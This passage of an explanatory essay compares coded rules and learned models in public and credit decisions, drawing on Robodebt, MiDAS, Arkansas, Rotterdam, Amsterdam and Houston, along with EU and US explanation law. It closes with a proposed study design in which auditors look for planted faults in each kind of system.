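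An invented example with simplified payment rules shows the fault. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. For an income y above A$150, the payment is

500 − 0.5 × (y − 150), but never less than zero.

A woman works from July to December, earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefits. Then she loses her job. From January to June she truthfully reports an income of zero and receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in total.

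Her tax record for the year lists A$26,000. The program divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job:

| January to June | Income per fortnight | Payment due per fortnight | Payment due over 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| After averaging | A$1,000 | A$75 | A$975 |

The difference, A$5,525, becomes her debt. With the 10% penalty that the department charged, she has to pay A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing.

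The same calculation is correct for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported zero. A tester who used only cases with steady wages would find no error, just as the student teams' bankruptcy tools worked for debtors with only one kind of debt. The program would also have found no debt for the woman if it had been given the dates of her job, because it would have spread the A$26,000 over July to December and assigned no income to the other months. But an employer could report the whole financial year as the period of work.

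That detail comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, whose overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Steady pay was a poor assumption for this population because, as an expert witness to the commission explained on Austaxpolicy, many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and students' work follows the academic year, which doesn't match the tax year.

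The department had compared tax records with reported income for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer then contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the program no longer left the decision to an officer. From September 2016 it sent out about 20,000 notifications a week, and averaging became the default for anyone who didn't reply. Only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 averaging had decided 76% of cases, creating debts for 99,404 people.

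### An official who examined the rules and approved them

Robodebt's rule contradicted the Social Security Act, but not because a programmer misread the Act. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. According to the royal commission, the proposal to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging, and falsely stated that the government would assess income in the same way as before.

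Outsiders identified the fault quickly. In December 2016, three months after the full launch, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. This shows an advantage of explicit rules, because once people understood that the program divided a total by the number of fortnights, they could explain why this was wrong without seeing any code.

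The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, then examined the system. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), the acting Ombudsman, concluded that the business rules, the conditions that the program applied, accurately captured the requirements of law and policy (Centrelink is the service that pays benefits). iTnews' *Ombudsman finds DHS 'deficient' in Centrelink data matching* quotes a qualification, that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The Act requires the actual income for each fortnight, so dividing a yearly total by 26 can't establish a debt, though it may be a reasonable guess when the total is all the department has.

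Advocates of explicit rules want an independent reviewer to compare the rules with the law. Here the Ombudsman did so and approved an unlawful rule, after officials had misled it. At first they supplied only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 warning and falsely claimed that the department had since changed the process to deal with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one of these officials had misled the Ombudsman intentionally, and that this was corrupt conduct.

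The deception only partly excuses the report. The royal commission found the officials' explanation unconvincing even on its face, and noted that employees of the department under investigation had contributed a good deal to the report. Clearer code would not have fixed either problem. The favourable report also did harm, because ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

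### Why it took until 2019 to stop

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected the appellant's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 a law firm sent the government draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but the government didn't have the draft finalised or act on it.

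Two recipients then sued in the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the lawsuit before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, who advised in September 2019 that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The second case, *Amato*, ended that November with a court declaration to the same effect. The government stopped relying on averaging alone five years after its own lawyers first warned about it.

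Most recipients had little chance of finding the fault in their own case. The department's notices did not explain the calculation, and it left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to get people to reply online. It asked about income from up to five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. A one-page derivation would have helped a lot. The woman in the example would have seen "A$1,000" beside a fortnight in which she had no job, and known at once what was wrong.

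A derivation would probably have exposed the program's software faults too. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The department had launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating its pilots.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that a body have the power to audit such systems and that important first-level tribunal decisions be published.

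### Who answered for Robodebt

The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. In 2020 the government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. These totals don't measure how much people owed. Some recipients had been overpaid, but averaging couldn't establish by how much, so the government cancelled their debts as well.

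A class action over Robodebt settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission later uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and in June 2026 the court set aside the orders approving that settlement. It allowed the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong involving abuse of official power, and approved A$475 million in further compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share and that the scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

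Individual officials faced milder consequences. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, found corrupt conduct by two, and cleared the other four. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions in its investigation couldn't be used in a criminal trial.

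The second round of compensation depended on emails, briefings and legal opinions. The program's rules could show that the department averaged income, but not who knew this was unlawful or when they knew it. Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping records of the whole process, which would cover this kind of evidence. The royal commission had to extract it afterwards from more than 958,000 documents.

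### Michigan's fraud accusations

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether recipients had committed fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found the system had been wrong in 93% of those reviewed, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

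The figure applies to determinations made by the computer system, according to the Associated Press (2017). A further review covered about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and its results were less extreme. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had confirmed about 52.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year and reversed 47.5%. Neither this reversal rate nor the earlier figure is an error rate for everything MiDAS decided, but even 47.5% is terrible for accusations of fraud.

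Local journalists had been reporting on the problem for about a year before the state's auditor criticised the agency in April 2016. Innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The auditor found that the agency needed to do more to tell people why it was accusing them of fraud. As with Robodebt, the people affected were best placed to spot a mistake but lacked the information they needed to find it.

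The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had announced in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. By August 2017 it had new leaders and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Nobody could have calculated the 93% error rate from the rules alone, because it depends on what the accused people had done. Reviewers had to go back to the case files and decide again. But a few files would have been enough to reveal the problem. If 93% of the computer's accusations were wrong from the start, a reviewer who picked five at random had a better than 99% chance of finding at least three mistakes. The same check works on a learned model and takes an experienced employee a few days.

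### Care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home help elderly and disabled people should get for tasks such as dressing and bathing. The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the algorithm was used with an assessment of each person to determine the hours.

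People who sued over the change alleged that it had cut their care by an average of 43%, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. That figure does not establish how many of the cuts were mistakes.

The early rulings mainly concerned how the state had introduced the algorithm. In 2016 a federal judge found that the department hadn't given people adequate notice of the new method, a decision that affected more than 7,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule for it, and a week later again ordered it to stop (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018). The department adopted an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The state's Supreme Court accepted this by five votes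 to two and overturned a finding that the department was in contempt of court, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

Orders like these help the people affected because a judge can stop a formula without proof that it is wrong. They would work just as well against a learned model. But the department could comply with an order about notice by publishing a rule, without improving the formula.

The dispute also shows why agencies adopt formulas for decisions that seem to need judgement. Medicaid, the public health insurance, paid for the care, and the federal agency that oversees it had approved the Arkansas programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. When the state asked whether nurses could take over again, a federal official replied that the agency wouldn't approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's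 *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

Under the federal position, the state couldn't let a nurse add hours when the formula gave too few to a person with an unusual combination of needs.

In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a further lawsuit by three disabled people over cuts to their services, and promised changes to prevent improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023). The algorithm had been introduced seven years earlier. Throughout, the clients depended on specialist lawyers from a legal aid organisation. Few people losing a few hours of care could have afforded such lawyers on their own.

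### Rotterdam's risk scores

Rotterdam used a learned model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture built it, according to *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023). From 2017, the model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score based on patterns in 12,707 earlier investigations (PS News, 2023).

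A high score could lead to an investigation, but did not by itself take away anyone's benefits. Some investigations involved only bank statements and proof of address. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, reported that in others, officials visited people's homes, searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and that small errors could lead to cuts or large demands for repayment.

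In 2021 the city paused the model after government-backed external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results (Rainforest Journalism Fund). Journalists later measured the bias.

Reporters at Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years trying to obtain training data, model files and code from public agencies, and filed more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was unusually open, but even there officials sent some key information only by accident, as Feathers recounts.

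With the model and its training data, the journalists could reconstruct the system and test it. They found that it discriminated by ethnicity and gender and was inaccurate (Rainforest Journalism Fund). Casper and colleagues recommend this access for audits. A tester who has the model can change only the gender in one person's record and see whether the score changes. Someone who received a letter about an investigation could not do this, since they saw only one outcome and didn't know whether the model was involved.

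The city could have run such tests from the first day, but it told reporters that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. So the model's opacity explains only part of the delay.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for closer investigation. It used an explainable boosting machine, the readable type of model that Krishnamoorthy compared with shorter rule sets, so a reviewer could see how much each data point contributed to a score. The model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it flagged, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of systems in use.

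The city also tested the model for bias and consulted both academics and a council of welfare recipients. The council sharply criticised the project. Early tests showed ethnic bias, so the city adjusted the model before trying it on real applications. The pilot still produced biased results, and the model was no more effective than human caseworkers (Lighthouse Reports). Some of the remaining bias was against women, and the city abandoned the system (Rainforest Journalism Fund).

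Readability didn't reveal these problems in advance, because finding them took data on outcomes, as it does for a written rule.

Still, this is the best-handled of the five cases. The city had promised in its register entry to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for citizens, and it stopped when the results were poor. It also gave journalists pilot data and several versions of the model in response to a records request (Pulitzer Center), so outsiders could check its account. Australia's government had pilot results too, but it expanded Robodebt without a proper evaluation. That difference in conduct mattered more than whether the system used a coded rule or a learned model.

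### Correcting everyone's decision at once

Robodebt does offer one strong argument for explicit rules. The department had applied the same faulty step to every averaged debt, so a court could reject the step without examining hundreds of thousands of people's wages, and the woman in the example wouldn't have needed to find her payslips. According to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a 2021 declaration followed the one in *Amato* and stated that, subject to certain conditions, a debt decision was invalid if the government had relied solely on averaged tax data.

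Correcting past decisions this way would be harder in Rotterdam. Suppose a court ruled that the city must not count gender against anyone. The city could run the old model again without the gender input, but other inputs might still carry much of the same information. It would have to decide what a fair model would have looked like before it could say who should not have been investigated. A court could reject every decision that used the model, but this would treat people the bias had affected the same as people it hadn't.

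But the advantage depends on the kind of fault. In Australia, averaging could never prove a debt by itself, whatever the person had earned. Whether an accusation in Michigan was false depended on the claimant's conduct, so the agency had to review thousands of files even though a coded system had made the accusations. A government also needs to know which decisions the faulty rule affected. Australia could cancel the right debts only because it could identify those based on averaging.

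Because Robodebt's rule was simple, a remedy for everyone affected was possible, but people got it only after two court cases and a class action.

### Why the cases can't show which type fails more often

These cases show that a government can keep using a readable rule for years after people have pointed out that it is wrong. They also show how much correcting errors depends on access to the system, people with the expertise to test or challenge it, and appeals whose results apply to more than the person who appealed. We can't estimate how often either type of system fails from three coded systems and two learned ones.

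The number of known scandals depends on three things:

known scandals = systems in use × share that fail badly × share of failures that become public.

Suppose governments run 1,000 coded systems and 100 learned ones, 2% of each type fail badly, and half of those failures become public. The public would hear of ten coded failures and one learned failure, even though both types are equally reliable. The numbers would be the same if learned models failed three times as often but each of their failures was a third as likely to become public. These figures are invented, but governments have used coded rules for longer and more widely than learned models.

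Errors in coded rules are probably more likely to be exposed than errors in learned scores. Someone with an impossible debt has a figure to dispute, and thousands of people with the same complaint can attract a journalist. But someone whom a model has ranked slightly too high for an investigation may never find out. However, a coded rule that wrongly refuses a small benefit to people who don't know they qualify could also go unnoticed for decades.

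Which scandals come to light also depends on which models investigators choose to study, so an untested model's absence from a list of scandals is not evidence that it works. Reporters could study Rotterdam's model closely because the city released it, but most of the other places they contacted were less forthcoming. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias.

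## What the law requires organisations to explain

Most people affected by Robodebt, MiDAS or Rotterdam's model could not find out how the system had assessed them. European data protection law gives many people in that position a right to an explanation, and US law gives one to people refused credit. Some of these duties to explain apply to any automated decision, while others depend on whether the software counts as artificial intelligence.

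### A refusal over a €10 phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights apply whether the software uses coded rules or a learned model.

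In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing that her credit standing was very good.

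An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

The Court of Justice held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. If the real assessment differed from the score she received, the company must explain the difference. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

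An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check the company's account. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might instead tell her how much a change in her data would have altered the result.

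Most people would find that more useful than a formula, but it is harder to verify. CK could hire someone to recalculate her score from the expert's list, whereas she would have to trust the company about what a change would have done.

When a company claims that information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which may have to verify it and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled this out because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

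### Refusing a loan by rule and by score

Suppose a lender refuses any loan that would bring an applicant's monthly repayments above 40% of income. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, already repays €700, and wants a loan that costs another €150. The calculation is

(700 + 150) / 2,000 = 42.5%.

The lender can tell her the limit, her own percentage, and that she would have passed if her existing repayments had been €650. This would probably satisfy the ruling. She could then reply that one of her loans ended last month.

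A second lender uses an opaque model with 200 inputs and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. The model predicts a 13% chance for the applicant, so the lender refuses her. To explain the refusal, the lender changes her existing repayments from €700 to €500 in the model's inputs and runs it again. The prediction falls to 9%, so the lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if her repayments had been €500.

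But suppose a different postcode would have lowered the prediction to 8%. The explanation about repayments would still be true, but it would omit what she would most want to contest. The lender would have to tell her that it used her postcode, because she must be able to understand which of her data it used. She still might not learn how much it mattered unless the lender tested this and chose to tell her.

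*Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) argues that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. Like Rudin, Douglas objects that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards only approximate it. That objection is weaker against the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, because the lender produces it by running the real model. The difficulty is choosing which of many possible changes to report.

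Douglas also accepts that readable models tend to be less accurate, though Rudin found little difference on structured data, which makes up most of a credit file.

The first lender can explain its decision more easily because its rule is short. If the rule had hundreds of intersecting conditions, a complete derivation would fail the test just as a complex formula does, and someone would have to select the steps that mattered. Using a simple system, such as a short scorecard fitted to data, therefore helps a lender comply with the ruling more than using written rules does.

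### Which systems count as AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for some systems that meet its definition of an AI system. The definition's central condition is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" that infer from encoded knowledge.

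People write the rules of many knowledge-based systems too, so the two statements are hard to reconcile. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) try to draw the line. They exclude "basic data processing", in which a program follows fixed human-written rules without machine learning or logic-based inference. They include expert systems and deductive engines that apply encoded rules to new situations. For the systems described so far, the likely results are:

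| System | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|
| R1 to R3 as ordinary "if" statements | Probably not |
| The British Nationality Act in Prolog | Probably |
| A scorecard fitted by logistic regression | Disputed |
| A language model that applies a written policy | Yes |
| A language model that supplies facts to R1 to R3 | Almost certainly |

The first two rows show that the boundary between AI and other software is odd. A programmer could rewrite the Prolog rules as ordinary "if" statements that give the same answer in every case, and the system might no longer count as AI. An organisation that wanted to avoid the Act would then have a reason to drop the solver, and it would lose the derivation too unless the programmer added a way to record one.

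The guidelines aren't consistent about expert systems either. They give early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) criticised the draft for copying and magnifying the recital's contradictions on human-written rules. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

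Some learned models may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The guidelines exclude systems used to speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Logistic regression, which fits a weight to each input to estimate a probability, is a traditional way to build credit scores. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) objects that logistic regression falls within the definition. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so those that meet the definition would come under its strictest rules for permitted systems.

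Those rules include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An organisation whose program only executes fixed rules may not have to do any of this, however much harm it does. Robodebt's averaging looks like basic data processing, so a European government could probably run the same program without the AI Act applying. A model like Rotterdam's would count as AI and probably as high-risk. Both would still have to comply with data protection law.

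This gap doesn't cover every system built on explicit rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" among the technologies that outside assessors may be approved to check. But the list doesn't define which rule-based programs belong in that category.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

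The GDPR right covers only decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice widened this coverage in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right still does not apply if an employee genuinely weighs the case.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of those cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role, an organisation has to know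 what happened before and after the software ran, so it would need some of the process records that Cobbe and colleagues recommend for reviewability.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86, since both laws require explanations to be meaningful. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons whenever they refuse an explanation.

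Article 86's application date is not entirely clear. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, because the July amendments don't list it among the provisions they postpone. But it depends on these systems being classified as high-risk, and the amendments postpone the classification rules, along with most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out.

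Someone refused a loan today could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it refers directly to the Act's existing list of high-risk uses. But the lender has a strong reply, because under the amended transitional rules the Act applies to high-risk systems introduced before the classification date only if their design changes significantly after it. An unchanged credit model could therefore stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

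### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. This duty applies whether a person, a set of rules or a learned model made the decision. Telling applicants that they failed the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough.

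The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. CK can demand a fuller explanation in Austria.

With a scoring system, the lender also has to decide which factors were the principal ones. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Some invented figures show that the choice matters:

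| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 25 | 33 |

The first method identifies debt as the main reason, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10 for credit history. The second identifies credit history, with 18 points against 8 for debt, even though the applicant and the model are the same. A lender that refuses people under a single written rule doesn't have to choose between methods, because failing the rule is the reason for the refusal.

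In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it added that a lender can't just tick the closest item on the government's sample form if the real reason is something else. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

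### Secret scores for teachers in Houston

The US Constitution also requires public bodies to follow a fair procedure before they take away certain interests, such as a protected job. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge applied this requirement to a learned model. The school district used software from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on students' test scores, and teachers who scored poorly could lose their jobs. SAS kept the software secret. Even the teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, was unable to reproduce the teachers' scores.

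The district admitted that data-entry mistakes or faults in the code could make a score wrong. It also told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score without rerunning the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. The judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and allowed this claim to go to trial. The district then settled.

The objection was to secrecy, as in Arkansas it was to inadequate notice, so it would apply equally to a secret formula written by a person. A published rule would have answered the objection more easily, because each teacher could have repeated the calculation.

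The judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, since the Constitution allows governments to use fairly crude tools. Their main claim could go ahead even though nobody had established that any particular score was wrong. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice likewise defined what the company owed CK and left the Vienna court to find out why CK had been refused despite a very good score. These rulings establish which explanation an organisation owes, but they can't show whether coded rules or learned models produce true explanations more often, because nobody in these cases compared a large number of stated reasons with what the systems had done.

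## How a direct comparison could be run

No published study appears to have had professional auditors review the same decisions made by explicit constraints and by a learned model. The closest is an experiment in which participants, mostly students, decided Dutch immigration cases themselves.

### Thirty immigration cases

Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, had participants grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or residence permits. They compared decisions made without help, with suggestions from coded rules, and with suggestions from a machine learning model. With the coded rules, participants could look up the rules and data behind a suggestion. With the model, they saw only how certain it was. Half of the suggestions were wrong in both cases. The average numbers of correct decisions were:

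| Participants | No help | Machine learning | Coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without experience | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| With experience | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

On average, people scored 1.15 cases out of 30 higher with the rules than with the model. If the 60 scores behind each average came from different people, which is unclear from the paper, the 95% interval for this difference is about 0.1 to 2.2 cases. Experience made a bigger difference (3.3 cases), although it mostly meant having once applied for a Dutch permit.

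This is some evidence for explicit rules, but the two systems made different mistakes. The rules lacked some exceptions and couldn't interpret ambiguous descriptions, while the model had learned from skewed data. The rules' mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

The suggestions were also wrong half of the time, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, yet people who received them did better than people who didn't. Something other than their accuracy must have helped, perhaps the displayed rules, the certainty figure, or a second look at cases where the advice seemed odd. An auditor whose system is usually right has much less reason to be suspicious of its advice.

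### One policy, three systems

A direct test needs a policy that an organisation applies, with enough past decisions to fit a model. A large retailer's refund policy would work, because it has firm deadlines and probably at least one term, like hardship, that requires judgement. One team would encode the policy as rules, a second would fit a scorecard to past refund decisions, and a third would give the policy to a language model.

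The systems have to be equally accurate, or the auditors of the least accurate one will have more natural errors to find. The researchers could use only cases on which all three systems agree, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments that both of their models priced alike. This excludes cases where the systems disagree, which are probably the hardest, so the researchers should report how many they excluded.

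Researchers would then randomly assign each professional auditor to one of the three systems. All auditors would get the written policy, the case files, the log, an hour per file and a screen for submitting test cases. They would also get everything their assigned system can show, whether rules and derivations, points, or the language model's instructions and stated reasons.

Presentation can matter as much as content. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), 41 people read rules about who could access a computer system. Only 29 correctly described all the outside access when they read the raw rules, but all 41 did when they read a summary of what the rules allowed. They were also faster with the summary, averaging 108 seconds instead of 147. If a comparison showed auditors raw code for the rules but a polished screen for the language model,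 it would mostly measure the difference in presentation.

Auditors also treat their own tools differently from other people's. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that in an experiment, auditors who had inherited a data test with a memo on its development followed up a red flag only 34% of the time. Auditors who had developed the test followed up more often, and those who had inherited it with little explanation did so less often. In the proposed study, therefore, nobody should audit a system they helped to build, and the groups should get memos of similar length and detail.

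### Planting the faults

The researchers would plant four kinds of fault, and the same customers should get the same wrong decisions under all three systems:

| Fault | Encoded rules | Scorecard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | `< 30` instead of `<= 30` | Points for a timely return stop at day 29 | Training examples refuse day 30 |
| Missing exception | No R2 | No points for hardship | Training examples ignore hardship |
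| Wrong fact | Warehouse records an unused coat as used | Same | Same |
| Decision departs from its rule | R1 grants a refund, but the payment software refuses it | Score is high enough, but the software refuses | Model grants a refund, but the software refuses |

For the language model, the researchers must choose how to introduce the error, and their choice could decide the result. An error introduced through training doesn't appear in any text an auditor could read. If the researchers put the error in the policy text given to the model, an auditor could find it by comparing two documents, as with the encoded rules. Real systems can have either kind of error. The researchers should choose one before they start, and ideally repeat the experiment with the other.

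A wrong fact doesn't always change a decision. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that requires both residency and a job. A mistake about residency can reverse an approval, but it makes no difference if the applicant has no job. At the shop, a customer in hardship gets a refund under R2 even if the warehouse wrongly records the coat as used. An auditor might see that error and reasonably ignore it, so every planted error should change the outcome.

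Missing exceptions will probably be the hardest errors to find. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 online workers one explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether it contained an error. The workers flagged 69.0% of planted contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Confident wording made them less likely to report an error, so the language model's reasons should be written in a neutral tone.

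### What to measure

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since an auditor who reports every file as faulty finds every fault. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tested AI auditors on code, switching to a stronger model lowered the detection rate by 26.4 percentage points but also reduced false alarms on correct code from 16.0% to 3.3%. Under a looser definition of a finding, the stronger model detected more. Each human auditor should therefore review two files in random order, one with a planted fault and one without.

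Someone can notice a fault but misidentify its cause, so detection and diagnosis need separate scores. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) measured whether people judged a language model's reasoning correctly, whether they found the faulty step, and how long they took. People judged the reasoning and found the faulty step most accurately with an interactive graph. In the proposed study, an auditor who notices the wrong refusal on day 30 but wrongly blames the warehouse would get credit for detection but not for diagnosis.

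To test repair, the auditor would propose a correction, and a programmer who doesn't know about the planted fault would implement it. The researchers would then run the system on several hundred new cases. A repair succeeds if it corrects the affected decisions without making any others wrong. Encoded rules should do well on this test. Lawyers using the contract reviewer built by Malik, Singh and Azad could correct one question or formula without changing the rest, whereas retraining a language model may change answers that were right.

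The researchers also need to record how long each team spends building its system. Halfway through, the retailer could extend the deadline from 30 days to 60, and the researchers could count the hours and new errors involved in each update. Suppose the encoded rules take 300 hours to build and the language model takes 60, but an audit takes 1.5 hours with the rules and 2.5 with the model. The rules save time overall after

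(300 − 60) / (2.5 − 1.5) = 240 audits.

At one audit a month, that takes 20 years. These figures are invented and leave out the value of the extra faults auditors find, which could easily matter more than the hours.

### How many auditors

Suppose auditors find 60% of faults with one system and 40% with another. The number needed in each group, with one fault per auditor, is

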